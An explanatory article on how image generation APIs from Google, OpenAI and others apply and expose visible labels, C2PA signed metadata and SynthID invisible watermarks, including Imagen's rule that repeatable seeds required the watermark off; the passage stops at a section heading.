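# Watermark and provenance settings in image generation APIs

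## Visible labels, signed metadata and invisible watermarks

An image generation API is an interface through which a company sells the use of its image model. A customer's software sends a description, and the company's servers return an image file. Many of these companies mark the file as AI-made by putting a logo on the picture, attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a signal in the pixels. Some do two of these at once. These marks carry provenance, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry coalition behind the main technical standard, defines as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content". Customers can switch off some marks but have no control over others.

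### From the request to the viewer

Suppose a firm sells a greeting-card app that generates images through an API. The company that runs the image model is the API provider. The card firm is the deployer because it builds a product on the API and chooses the settings. EU law gives "deployer" a narrower meaning. The person who types a prompt into the app is the end user.

The app's server sends the provider a request containing those words, the name of a model and any options the API offers. The provider's model makes the picture. If the provider uses an invisible watermark, its software may then alter the pixels very slightly to embed it. Next, the software writes the file and signs a record of where it came from. The watermark has to be added before signing because the record includes a digest of the file, which would no longer match if the pixels changed. The file goes back to the card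 firm, which may shrink it, convert it from PNG to JPEG and put its own logo over a corner. The end user posts the picture of a fox in a raincoat, the social network compresses it again, and a stranger sees it on a phone.

The provider decides which marks exist and which of them a request can change. The deployer controls the settings that the provider exposes, but having the file probably gives it more power. Even if the deployer cannot switch off signed metadata, saving the picture in another format can still remove it. End users write the prompt and can use only the settings the app passes on to them. The social network decides what its upload process strips and whether viewers are told about any remaining marks.

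### Visible labels

A visible label carries information that people can read directly from the image, usually as a logo, an icon or a few words. The provider's software can add it after the image is generated, or the model can draw it as part of the image. OpenAI uses the second method and tells customers who want a label to ask for one in the prompt, for example with "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image."

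Anyone can read a visible label without a tool, and almost anyone can remove it by cropping out the corner or asking an AI editor to paint over it. A caption beside the image is lost when someone copies the image from the page. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, adds that forgers can put a label on a real photograph to discredit it. According to the study, labels are still useful among people who are not trying to deceive anyone, because they help make disclosure normal.

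### C2PA metadata

Metadata is information stored in the same file as the image. Cameras have long recorded details such as the date and exposure this way, and anyone can edit them. C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, is digitally signed so that later changes can be detected. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard draws on two older projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin from the BBC and Microsoft.

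C2PA (2025) divides the signed record, called a manifest, into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file. The claim gathers them and ties them to the signer, and the signature makes later changes to the claim detectable. Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". For an AI image, its digitalSourceType field records that an AI system performed the action. The other assertion, called the hard binding, holds a hash of the file.

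A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and finding a second image with the same number is practically impossible. The provider's software computes the hash, writes it into the manifest, and signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds. It attaches a certificate in which an outside authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to, say, OpenAI. Websites prove their identity to browsers in the same way. The software can also add a time-stamp from an independent service to show that the claim was signed before the certificate expired.

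To check the file, a validator program hashes it again and compares the result with the hash stored in the manifest. It also tests the signature with the public key and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for a checking service that developers can call, lists four possible outcomes: trusted, valid, invalid and not_present. A manifest is invalid if somebody edits the picture in software that leaves the old manifest in place, because the hash no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file and has no manifest at all. Re-encoding and most uploads also remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, so a missing manifest is no evidence either way.

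If an image's manifest is stripped, C2PA can recover it through a soft binding. A validator uses an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A fingerprint is a rough digest of how the image looks, and it survives small edits. It adds nothing to the image, so it is not a mark in the sense used here.

The signature shows that nobody has altered the statements since they were signed, but they may still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how a manifest that credits a human author can pass every cryptographic check even though an AI model generated the image. Validators also disagree. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) describes a signature, made with a compromised credential, that Adobe's inspection tool still reported as valid more than six months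 later, while another checker reported it as invalid. C2PA had made checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is in the pixels, so there is no separate part of the file to strip. The best documented one for images is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. OpenAI, ElevenLabs and NVIDIA have adopted it too, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, notes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the image version as two neural networks, an encoder that writes the mark and a decoder that reads it. In simplified form, their training looks for the pair that solves

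$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\left[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is an image, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder, and *τ* is a randomly chosen everyday change, such as a crop, compression or a colour filter. The penalty *ℓ* applies when the decoder misses a mark that is there (first term) or finds one that is not (second term). The final condition keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked copy below a small limit *ε*. Raising *ε* makes the mark more robust but also easier to see.

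The encoder adds the watermark to a finished image, whichever model made it. Other schemes add it during generation, which can preserve image quality but ties the watermark to one model. Google wanted a single scheme for all its current and future models. Gowal and colleagues also note that a watermark added afterwards is easier to "simply turn on or off", which is directly relevant to API settings.

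An invisible watermark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, about as much as seventeen characters of plain text. That is enough for an identifier but far too little for the history that a manifest can hold. A provider can use the payload to tell apart customers who share one watermarking system. Gowal and colleagues discuss deriving payloads from private keys, which should make it harder for someone who has obtained an encoder to write a payload that passes as another customer's. Otherwise, SynthID's secrecy depends mostly on keeping its encoder and decoder behind a service.

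SynthID detects a watermark separately from reading its payload, so a detector can find a watermark whose payload is too damaged to read. The decoder computes a detection score and reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked images in which the detector reports a watermark, and the false negative rate is the share of watermarked images that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

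Gowal and colleagues compare systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a detector that scans many images can still flag many unmarked ones. Suppose it scans a million images, of which 10,000 carry a watermark, and catches 99% of those. It flags 9,900 marked images and 990 unmarked ones, so one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 1,000 of the million carry a watermark, about half of the flags are wrong at the same threshold.

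Gowal and colleagues set the threshold using a collection of images known to be unmarked. For each picture they test, they count how many of these images score at least as high, add one, and divide by the size of the collection plus one. With 9,999 unmarked images, four of which score at least as high, the result is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Flagging a picture only when the result is 0.001 or less limits the false positive rate to 0.1%, provided the collection resembles the images the detector is used on. A second test, against images known to be marked, lets the detector abstain when the evidence is unclear.

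Only someone with access to the detector can read an invisible watermark. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which a small group can read, from restricted ones, which licensed parties such as journalists can read, and public ones, which have a decoder open to all. An attacker who can query a detector without limit can keep altering an image until the detector no longer finds the watermark. OpenAI therefore limits queries to its checker, and Google caps the one in its Gemini app at about ten images a day. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app recognises SynthID only on content from Google's own tools, although other companies now use the same watermark. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google gave a SynthID detector a full release in October 2026, with support for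 Apple's models due "soon".

An invisible watermark often remains readable after screenshots and light edits, but heavy cropping, strong compression, added noise or running the image through another generative model can destroy it. Some images never get a watermark, such as nearly uniform ones, which have nowhere to hide a signal. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving these unmarked.

### What a detection means

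A detected mark is evidence that a particular company's tool processed the file. OpenAI says the signal alone does not show "whether, or to what extent" its tools generated or edited the content. A photographer who asks an AI editor to remove a lamp post from a real street may get back a file with the same watermark as a fully generated street scene. Google says a positive SynthID result means that its AI created or edited "all or part" of the image. Neither company's result identifies who made the picture or establishes that it is false, since an accurate diagram made with AI also carries the mark. The lack of a mark does not establish that a picture is true, because a photograph staged with an ordinary camera has none.

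Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they were not, and Google updated the tool. Such a flag could result from someone running a genuine photograph through an AI editor, a false positive, or a forged mark, and readers cannot tell which from the flag alone.

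A "not detected" result is even weaker evidence of an image's origin. The image may come from another company's model or from an older model that added no mark, or its mark may have degraded. OpenAI lists these possibilities and draws no conclusion from such a result. Google's help page says that if the app finds no SynthID watermark, the image "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". That claim is too strong, since the same page says a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

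### Fixed, default-on, opt-in and absent

A mark's status depends on how much control the customer has over it, and can be fixed, default-on, opt-in or absent. A fixed mark is one that the API always adds and the customer cannot remove. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the guide to the image models on its Gemini API, states, "All generated images include a SynthID watermark." A default-on mark is added unless the customer switches it off. According to Google Cloud's documentation, SynthID is added by default to images from Imagen, another Google model, and a field named addWatermark controls it. An opt-in mark is added only if the customer asks for it. The clearest example is for text, where OpenAI's API customers can turn on a watermark in their project or organization settings. A mark is absent if the API does not offer it.

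Whether users can remove a mark depends on which mark it is and how they access the model. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Lashari complained that a visible star had begun to appear on images and was breaking workflows that fed one image into the next. A reply said that the star appeared only in AI Studio, Google's web workbench for developers, and that linking a paid API key would remove it, so the label was fixed only for accounts without one.

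"Fixed" means that the API has no setting to turn the watermark off. It doesn't guarantee a watermark in every image, since the API can still return a nearly blank image without one.

### The provenance floor

A provenance floor is the minimum machine-readable marking that every output carries, whatever the customer's settings. A visible label does not count towards it, because the label is meant for people to read. Signed metadata does count, but a floor made of metadata alone is weak, since a single screenshot removes it. The floor applies to images as they leave the API. Coverage is the share of a given set of AI-made images that carry a mark when they leave the generator, so it should be complete for the output of a provider that has a floor. If an image is too plain for a watermark, signed metadata can provide the mark instead.

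A default-on mark does not provide a floor, even if few customers ever turn it off, because one setting removes it. A contract term does not provide one either. OpenAI, for example, tells users of its checker not to use repeated queries to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark. That may give it grounds to act against a customer who breaks the rule, but if the customer succeeds, the image is still unmarked.

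A legal duty is different because a government imposes it and the company chooses how to comply. The EU's AI Act requires marks on generated text. OpenAI responded by watermarking the text that ChatGPT produces in the EU, but it left API customers everywhere to turn the watermark on themselves, so the API has no minimum marking for text despite the legal duty. Companies can also mark content before the law requires it. OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), well before the EU's marking rules applied.

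### An optional label and a fixed watermark

As of late 2026, OpenAI's image API embeds an invisible SynthID watermark in every image and attaches C2PA metadata to every file it returns. Customers cannot turn off either one. They can also add a visible label by asking for it in the prompt. If an app forwards prompts unchanged, its end users can request the label as easily as the deployer can.

The card firm does not ask for a visible label, and it loses the C2PA manifest when it converts the file to JPEG. The stranger with the phone therefore sees no sign of AI, even though the API applied the minimum marking by sending the image out with both a manifest and a watermark. If the stranger uploads the picture to OpenAI's checker, it should return not_present for C2PA and, if the watermark has survived two rounds of compression, detected for SynthID. The stranger would then know that an OpenAI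 tool processed the picture, but not whether the end user started from a real photograph of a fox, or the name of the card firm.

Signed metadata and invisible watermarks serve people who check for them. OpenAI warns customers that its machine-readable marks do not replace any visible notice they may have to give viewers. In August 2026, Google let people switch off the visible watermark in its consumer apps Gemini and Flow, but kept SynthID and C2PA metadata in place. TechRadar quotes Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge, calling this a balance "between creative control and safety". The visible watermark is on by default, and Thurrott reports that people cannot switch it off in countries whose law requires it.

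"Fixed" here applies only to images from OpenAI's own API, and even there OpenAI excepts models that it is about to retire, such as gpt-image-1. For OpenAI models offered through Microsoft's Azure cloud, watermark coverage varies by model and type of content, and OpenAI refers questions to Microsoft. A card firm that moved its account from one service to the other could therefore lose the guaranteed marking even if it kept using the same model.

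## Google's Imagen: repeatable images only with the watermark off

Google sold its Imagen image models to businesses until 2026 through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building on AI models. Vertex AI customers who wanted to generate the same image twice had to turn off the SynthID watermark.

Image generators normally return a different image each time. Imagen is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges, so different noise leads to a different fox. A program generates the noise entirely from one starting number, the seed. If the card firm sends the same seed, prompt and settings, the model starts from the same noise and should produce the same picture. The firm might use this to check whether an update to its own app has changed its images, or to try one new word in the prompt while keeping the rest of the scene roughly the same.

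### The rule

Google Cloud's guide to seeds, *Generate deterministic images*, describes addWatermark as an optional true-or-false field. If the customer leaves it out, Google's servers treat it as true and add a SynthID watermark. A seed can be any whole number from 1 to 2,147,483,647, but it gives repeatable output only when addWatermark is set to false.

Repeatability also depended on a setting called enhancePrompt, which has a language model rewrite the customer's prompt before Imagen uses it. *Generate images*, a copy of Google's API reference for Imagen, warns that a seed won't work when this setting is on, because the rewriting produces a new prompt and so a new image. The setting was on by default in the models that supported it. Google's sample request for seeds turns off only the watermark, so a customer who copied it for one of those models could still have got a different image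 each time.

The two requests below both turn rewriting off, which leaves the watermark as the only difference. This one has a seed and says nothing about the watermark:

```json
{
  "instances": [{"prompt": "a fox in a raincoat"}],
  "parameters": {
    "sampleCount": 1,
    "enhancePrompt": false,
    "seed": 42
  }
}
```

A customer who sends a seed with the watermark on cannot get a repeatable image. Google does not document whether the server rejects the request with an error or ignores the seed and returns a watermarked image. *Generate images* says only that a seed "isn't available" while the watermark is on. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.aiplatform.v1.schema.predict.params*, a technical reference for the same platform, is more specific about other fields. It states that a request with an unsupported text embedding size fails with an error, and that the server ignores one child-safety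 setting unless the account is on an allowlist. It has no such note for an Imagen seed sent with the watermark on.

This request turns the watermark off:

```json
{
  "instances": [{"prompt": "a fox in a raincoat"}],
  "parameters": {
    "sampleCount": 1,
    "enhancePrompt": false,
    "seed": 42,
    "addWatermark": false
  }
}
```

A request that sets a seed and turns the watermark off returns an image without SynthID, and sending the same request again returns the same image. With a sampleCount of 4, it returns the same four images each time.

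A bug in Genkit, a toolkit for building AI apps, kept customers from turning off Imagen's SynthID watermark or using a seed. CatoPaus reported in *google-genai plugin deletes "falsy" parameters* that the plugin removed every setting whose value JavaScript treats as false before it passed a request on. This removed the setting that turned the watermark off, so Imagen's server used its default, which leaves the watermark on. CatoPaus quotes no error message, so the report doesn't show whether the server rejected the leftover seed or ignored it. A deployer would notice an error on the first day but might not notice an ignored seed until somebody compared two pictures.

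The conflict did not affect Imagen's early versions by default. In *Generate images*, addWatermark defaults to false for imagegeneration@002 and imagegeneration@005, and to true for imagegeneration@006 and Imagen 3. On the older models, setting a seed was enough to make images repeatable. Once Google made the watermark the default, the same request broke the rule, and a comment in Google's sample code marks addWatermark as required with a seed for "version 006 and greater". Google Cloud's technical reference still gives false as the default for Imagen generally, which contradicts the guides and is probably left over from the older models.

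### What remained after SynthID was off

Turning SynthID off does not seem to have removed any C2PA metadata, because Imagen's images probably had none. Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* lists the models whose output Google signs automatically. The list includes Gemini image models, the video model Veo and the music model Lyria 3, but no version of Imagen. It also includes early previews of Veo 2, so Google doesn't appear to have limited it to its newest models.

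Imagen on Vertex AI watermarked images by default, but customers could turn the watermark off. Images made that way left Google's servers with no machine-readable mark that Google documents. Gowal and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that SynthID was "currently watermarking all of Google's AI-generated imagery", which cannot have been true of these images.

These pictures still exist, which is another reason not to read a missing SynthID watermark as proof that Google AI wasn't involved.

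### Whether a seed and a watermark have to conflict

Generation and marking are separate steps:

$$x = G(p,s), \qquad x' = W(x,k,m)$$

*G* is the image model, *p* is the prompt and all the other settings, *s* is the seed, and *x* is the finished picture before watermarking. *W* is the watermark encoder, *k* is its secret key, *m* is the payload, and *x'* is the watermarked picture. SynthID's encoder works on a finished image, so watermarking comes after generation.

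Suppose the same prompt and seed always give the same *x*. If the key and payload also stay the same, and the encoder makes no random choices, *W* receives the same inputs each time and must return the same watermarked image *x'*.

A payload that changes from one image to the next prevents repeatable output, because the same unmarked picture is marked differently each time. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the encoder might raise it to 121 with one payload and lower it to 119 with another. An encoder that draws fresh random numbers for each image has the same effect even if the payload never changes.

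It is unclear whether SynthID's payload changes with each request. Gowal and colleagues write that Google adapts it to "different generative models, users and deployment scenarios". If the payload identified only the model or the customer, a customer who repeated a request would get the same pixels each time. With a customer identifier, two customers who sent the same prompt and seed would get slightly different pictures, but the difference wouldn't matter to either of them. A payload that included the time or a serial number for each request would prevent exact repetition.

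Even then, a provider could often make images repeatable by calculating the payload from the request. It could hash the customer's identifier, the model version, the prompt and the seed, and keep as many bits as the payload holds. The same request would then always produce the same payload, and different requests would almost always produce different ones. A similar calculation that also used a secret key could determine the encoder's random choices.

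This doesn't work if the provider wants to tell two identical requests apart, for example to learn which one produced a leaked picture. A detector reads only the pixels, so it must read the same payload from two identical pictures. Whatever the watermark's design, the provider therefore has to choose between exact repetition and a payload that identifies the individual request.

Many deployers could live with inexact repetition. SynthID's training holds each marked copy within the limit *ε* of the original. If the visible difference *d* behaves like an ordinary distance, two marked copies of the same picture, *x'*₁ and *x'*₂, can't be far apart either:

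$$d(x'_1,x'_2)\le d(x'_1,x)+d(x,x'_2)\le 2\epsilon$$

A new watermark payload each time would not matter to a person who wants the same picture of a fox again. Only an exact comparison of pixel values would fail, and a software test could avoid this by accepting small differences.

Even with the watermark off, the image might not repeat exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Google promises the "same" image in its guide to seeds and "consistent" results in its technical reference, but it doesn't say whether either word means that every pixel will match.

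### Identical pixels and identical files

Two files of the same picture can differ because of their C2PA manifests, even though signing doesn't change the pixels. A manifest may include a signed time-stamp, which would differ between a file signed at 10:00 and one signed at 10:05. Some signature methods also use fresh random numbers, so signing the same record twice gives two different signatures.

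A deployer who checks repeatability by hashing the whole file would wrongly conclude that the picture had changed. Comparing the decoded pixels avoids this mistake. Signed metadata doesn't change the pixels, so a provider can keep it and still support a seed. Only an invisible watermark can interfere with the pixels, under the conditions described above.

### Possible reasons for Google's rule

Google gives no reason for the rule in its guides to Imagen, so every explanation is an inference.

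Google may have used a watermark payload that changed with each image, or an encoder with randomness in it, and either would explain the rule. The reference for Virtual Try-On, a separate Google model that puts clothes on a picture of a person, also requires customers who supply a seed to set add_watermark to false. That suggests the cause was something the two products shared, such as the watermarking step, though Google's engineers may have copied the rule from one to the other.

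Another possible reason is maintenance. Customers can request a specific version of Imagen, which keeps *G* the same, but if Google improved the watermark encoder, the same seed would produce different pixels. To keep watermarked images repeatable, Google would have to preserve old encoders alongside old models, and it may have preferred not to promise that. Google may also have had security reasons for not offering repeatable watermarked output.

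SynthID doesn't write its watermark into the starting noise, as some schemes that add the mark during generation do. A seed is supposed to control that noise, so a conflict between seed and watermark would be easier to understand in those schemes.

Veo is the best evidence that Google could have avoided the conflict. Google Cloud's video generation parameters include a seed but no watermark switch, and Google promises "consistent video generation results" for the same seed and inputs. If Veo's videos carry SynthID, as Gowal and colleagues' statement about all of Google's AI imagery implies, Google was already offering seeds and watermarks together. "Consistent" may mean something looser than identical pixels, but Google could have made that looser promise for Imagen too, and it would have suited customers who cared only about how the picture looked.

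### The same models on the Gemini Developer API

Google also sold Imagen through the Gemini Developer API, its simpler service for developers. Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile and web apps, connects to both this API and Vertex AI. Vertex AI customers could disable SynthID, which was on by default, by setting addWatermark to false. According to Firebase's reference for Imagen settings, the same field on the Gemini Developer API "will default to true, and cannot be turned off".

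Even on Vertex AI, customers could turn the watermark off only through software, not in the Google Cloud console, the platform's website, according to Google Cloud's *Generate images using text prompts with Imagen on Vertex AI*. A designer at the card firm who used the website would have received a watermarked fox, while the firm's own program could have requested an unmarked one from the same account.

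The models were the same, so the difference was Google's choice to let one group of customers remove the watermark. Google allowed this even where customers couldn't get repeatable images. Firebase's Imagen settings have no seed field, yet they let Vertex AI customers turn SynthID off.

Google seems to have asked little of customers before letting them turn off the watermark. Its instructions require a cloud project with billing enabled, offer new customers $300 in free credit, and mention no application or review for turning off the watermark. Google did limit some other settings to approved customers, including the weakest level of its safety filter, but apparently not this one. It may have reasoned that cloud customers are businesses with contracts and legal duties of their own, and that they can decide how to disclose AI content, but the apparent lack of screening weakens that argument.

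In July 2025, Google extended the addWatermark option to the image-editing settings in its JavaScript SDK (NewReleases, *npm @google/genai 1.10.0*, 2025). In August, it added the option for Virtual Try-On and for a tool that places products in new scenes (NewReleases, *npm @google/genai 1.16.0*, 2025).

### Imagen's retirement

The switch disappeared because Google retired the models that had it. Google Cloud (2026) announced on 24 March that it was deprecating the Imagen generation endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. Firebase at first told customers that all Imagen models would shut down on 24 June 2026, while Google Cloud's emails to some customers gave 30 June. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* later changed the shutdown date to "as early as August 17, 2026" for both services.

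Google may have closed Imagen to new projects before the shutdown. *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404* (2026), a customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes a new cloud project that could not find any of the four Imagen models the customer tried, although Gemini image generation worked. The same request had succeeded in the customer's older project on 27 July, but the new project still had no access by 3 August. The post includes no answer from Google.

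Google directed customers to its Gemini image models, which it calls Nano Banana. These use a different endpoint, so deployers had to rewrite their code. Firebase's table of replacement settings lists addWatermark as "Not supported" and states that Gemini image models always return images with a SynthID watermark. Google therefore made SynthID mandatory on its cloud service by moving customers to these models.

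The move also added signed metadata. C# Corner's *Google expands AI transparency with SynthID detection in Gemini* reported in November 2025 that Google was starting to attach C2PA metadata to images from Nano Banana Pro, including those made on Vertex AI. Google Cloud now lists several Gemini image models whose output it signs automatically. A deployer that had used Imagen with the watermark off went from images with no documented mark to images with both a watermark and signed metadata, and Google documents no setting for turning off either.

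The Gemini model that Google first recommended did not appear to accept a mask (an outline of the exact area to edit), a feature several customers depended on. One person who replied in *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026) planned to move instead to flux-fill, an editing model from the German company Black Forest Labs. The watermark had nothing to do with that decision, but images made with another company's model would not carry Google's fixed watermark.

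### Seeds on the Gemini image models

It is less clear whether a Google Cloud customer can still get the same image twice. Firebase's migration guide does not mention seeds, but that proves little, since Firebase never offered a seed setting for Imagen. A reply in emerworth's older forum thread, *GenerationConfig Error*, explains that Google's Vertex AI software accepted a seed for Gemini models while the Gemini API did not, but the thread is about Gemini in general, not its image models. Even a service that accepts a seed may not return the same image each time.

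In *Multiple candidates (candidateCount) is not supported for image generation models*, a developer asked two Gemini 3 Pro models for several candidates at once and received an error. Sending separate requests did not help, because each produced a different image and they shared no seed. Firebase confirms that Gemini image models return one image per request and suggests running the request in a loop, which produces more images but doesn't make any of them repeatable.

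Google Cloud customers can therefore no longer turn the watermark off, and Google's migration guide offers no replacement for the repeatable images Google promised with Imagen. A deployer that needs exactly the same image of a fox again can save the original file. If it needs the fox in a yellow raincoat, it can send the saved image back to the model for editing, though the model may change other details too.

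## What other image APIs let customers change

Google brought its cloud service into line with most large image APIs when it made SynthID mandatory. Companies that document their marks generally add the machine-readable ones to every image and let customers control only the visible label. The table shows how each company documents its marks. "Undocumented" means the company's guide doesn't mention the mark, though its images may still carry it.

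| API | Visible label | C2PA metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current image models | Opt-in, through the prompt | Fixed | Fixed (SynthID) |
| OpenAI, gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5 | Undocumented | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Undocumented | Fixed | Varies by model |
| Google, Gemini image models | Absent | Fixed for the models Google Cloud lists | Fixed (SynthID) |
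| Amazon Nova Canvas (due to close 30 September 2026) | Undocumented | Fixed | Fixed |
| Stability AI's Stable Image Ultra on Amazon Bedrock | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Adobe Firefly | Opt-in | Fixed | Undocumented |
| Black Forest Labs | Undocumented | Fixed | Optional, with no documented setting |
| xAI | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |

A mark counts as fixed here if the company says it adds the mark to every image and describes no way to turn it off. None of these guides describes a request field, like Imagen's addWatermark, that switches an image mark on or off. Deployers still affect the marks indirectly, through the model they request, the company they buy it from and what they do with the file.

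### OpenAI's image marks and the models left out

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, alongside the C2PA metadata it had been attaching since 2024. It wanted both because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The marks apply to PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF files, so a deployer can't avoid them by switching between these formats.

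OpenAI says the policy covers API outputs "except for models planned for imminent deprecation". It names gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5 among the exceptions but doesn't say which marks they lack. Their images may well have C2PA metadata, since OpenAI was already signing images before it adopted SynthID, but the company doesn't promise either mark for them. In the documentation for its checking service, OpenAI warns that the checker may find nothing on an image from "a legacy generation model".

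Every API request names a model, so customers can avoid the watermark by requesting an older model while it remains available. If the card firm wrote gpt-image-1.5 into its code early in 2026 and has not changed it since, its fox images may have no SynthID watermark, even though nobody at the firm chose that. Another firm could request the old model deliberately to get unmarked images. This will stop working when OpenAI shuts the older models down, much as Google's watermark switch disappeared with Imagen.

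The August version of OpenAI's help page included advice to ask for a visible label in the prompt, but the November version leaves it out. The models probably still add a label when asked, but they draw it as part of the picture, so its size, position and even spelling could vary between images.

A deployer that needs the same label every time can add it with its own software, but changing the pixels makes OpenAI's manifest invalid. To avoid this, the deployer can use its own certificate to sign a new manifest that records the edit. A label that the model draws doesn't cause this problem, because OpenAI signs the file afterwards.

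### The same models through Microsoft

Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud for building AI applications. Microsoft has offered GPT-image-2 there since April 2026, a month before OpenAI announced SynthID for its own API.

OpenAI says only that watermark coverage on Azure varies by model and type of content. Microsoft's documentation for the older version of the Foundry portal says that all images from Azure OpenAI models include Content Credentials, which are signed metadata. A card firm buying GPT-image-2 from Microsoft can therefore expect a signed file, but it has to ask Microsoft whether the image will also carry an invisible watermark that survives a screenshot. OpenAI says it is working to extend its marks to more cloud services.

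### Text from the same API is unmarked by default

OpenAI does the opposite with text. Its API adds no watermark to text until a customer turns on a setting called "Allow text watermarking". An administrator can turn it on for a whole organization, under "Data controls", or for a single project, and chooses which models it applies to. OpenAI then watermarks the text as the model writes it, and the customer doesn't have to change each request.

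The watermark, textGrain, hides a pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it first gives every possible next token a probability. textGrain makes several altered versions of those probabilities, which average out to the original. If the versions count equally, this means

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(w)=p(w)$$

where *p(w)* is the model's original probability for the token *w*, *p_k(w)* is its probability in version *k*, and *K* is the number of versions. A secret key decides which version to use at each step, and the model then picks a token at random from that version.

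Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely to come next. One version might give "big" an 80% probability, and the other 20%. A reader wouldn't notice, because each word still appears about half the time across many sentences. Someone with the key knows which word was favoured at each step. Over 100 such choices, ordinary text would contain the favoured word about 50 times and watermarked text about 80 times.

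Most real text offers fewer free choices than this. The answer to a sum has one correct form, and code has few plausible next tokens, so the watermark pattern is faint or missing. Even in ordinary prose, detection rates ranged from 42% in Romanian to 69% in Spanish before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for the languages with lower rates.

OpenAI doesn't explain why image marks are fixed and the text mark is opt-in. Its tests found no measurable loss of quality and a negligible effect on speed, so they give no sign that either is the reason. In the August version of the help page, OpenAI described its goal as giving customers and developers "clear ways to meet their own transparency obligations", which implies that it sees marking API text as partly the customer's job. Another possible reason is that much of the text businesses get from an API may be code or short database entries, where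 a watermark would do little.

Customers who turn on the setting cannot easily check that it worked, because OpenAI approves access to the text detector separately and for now considers only research, academic and similar institutions. Image customers can use the public checker.

### The visible label in the Gemini app

On 14 August 2026, Google's Josh Woodward announced that users could turn off the small star that Google's consumer apps put on pictures. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* reports that the setting covers images, videos and music made in Gemini and in Flow, Google's video tool, with Google Search to follow. The setting affects only what a person makes afterwards, and Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* notes that files already downloaded keep their star.

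Android Authority reported in July that removing the star was among the ten most common requests when Woodward's team asked users what to improve. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) quotes him calling the change a "papercut fixed", meaning a small annoyance removed. He also said that Google was balancing creative control against safety, and that SynthID and C2PA metadata would stay.

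The label had previously depended on what people paid. According to TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made*, Google kept the star on images from its free and AI Pro plans in November 2025, which implies that people on more expensive plans could already get images without it. Linking a paid API key in AI Studio also removed the star, according to a reply on Google's developer forum. The August change let people on the free and AI Pro plans choose whether to include the star, but changed nothing for deployers using the API.

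The option doesn't appear in countries where the law requires a visible mark, but Google hadn't published a list of those countries when it made the announcement. Search Engine Journal found that, according to Flow's help page, videos made in India, South Korea or Vietnam always get a visible watermark. It inferred that the same rule would apply to images in Gemini, which is likely but unconfirmed. TechRadar also lists China, but doesn't attribute that to Google.

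In the same week, Google released Credentio, a free software library that lets other companies' apps check C2PA metadata without sending the file to Google. If many apps adopt it, more people may see a notice based on the metadata when the star is off. Until then, viewers have to suspect that a picture is AI-generated before they think to check it.

### What "watermark" refers to

Developers can easily misread these settings because companies use "watermark" for different kinds of marks. In the Gemini app, "Media Watermark" controls the visible star and does not affect SynthID. In Imagen's API, addWatermark controlled SynthID, not a visible star. OpenAI's "Allow text watermarking" controls a statistical pattern in words.

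In 2025, image APIs from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba had a field named watermark that controlled visible text in the corner of the picture. For ByteDance's Seedream models, the field was true by default and added a short "AI generated" notice. For Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Wan models, it was false by default. Both companies may have changed these defaults since, so neither is in the table of current settings.

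A developer who kept setting the watermark to false after moving from Imagen to Seedream would have removed a notice that viewers could see. On Imagen, that setting removed the only machine-readable mark that Google documented. The field names don't indicate this difference.

### Two marks at Amazon, one at Adobe and Black Forest Labs

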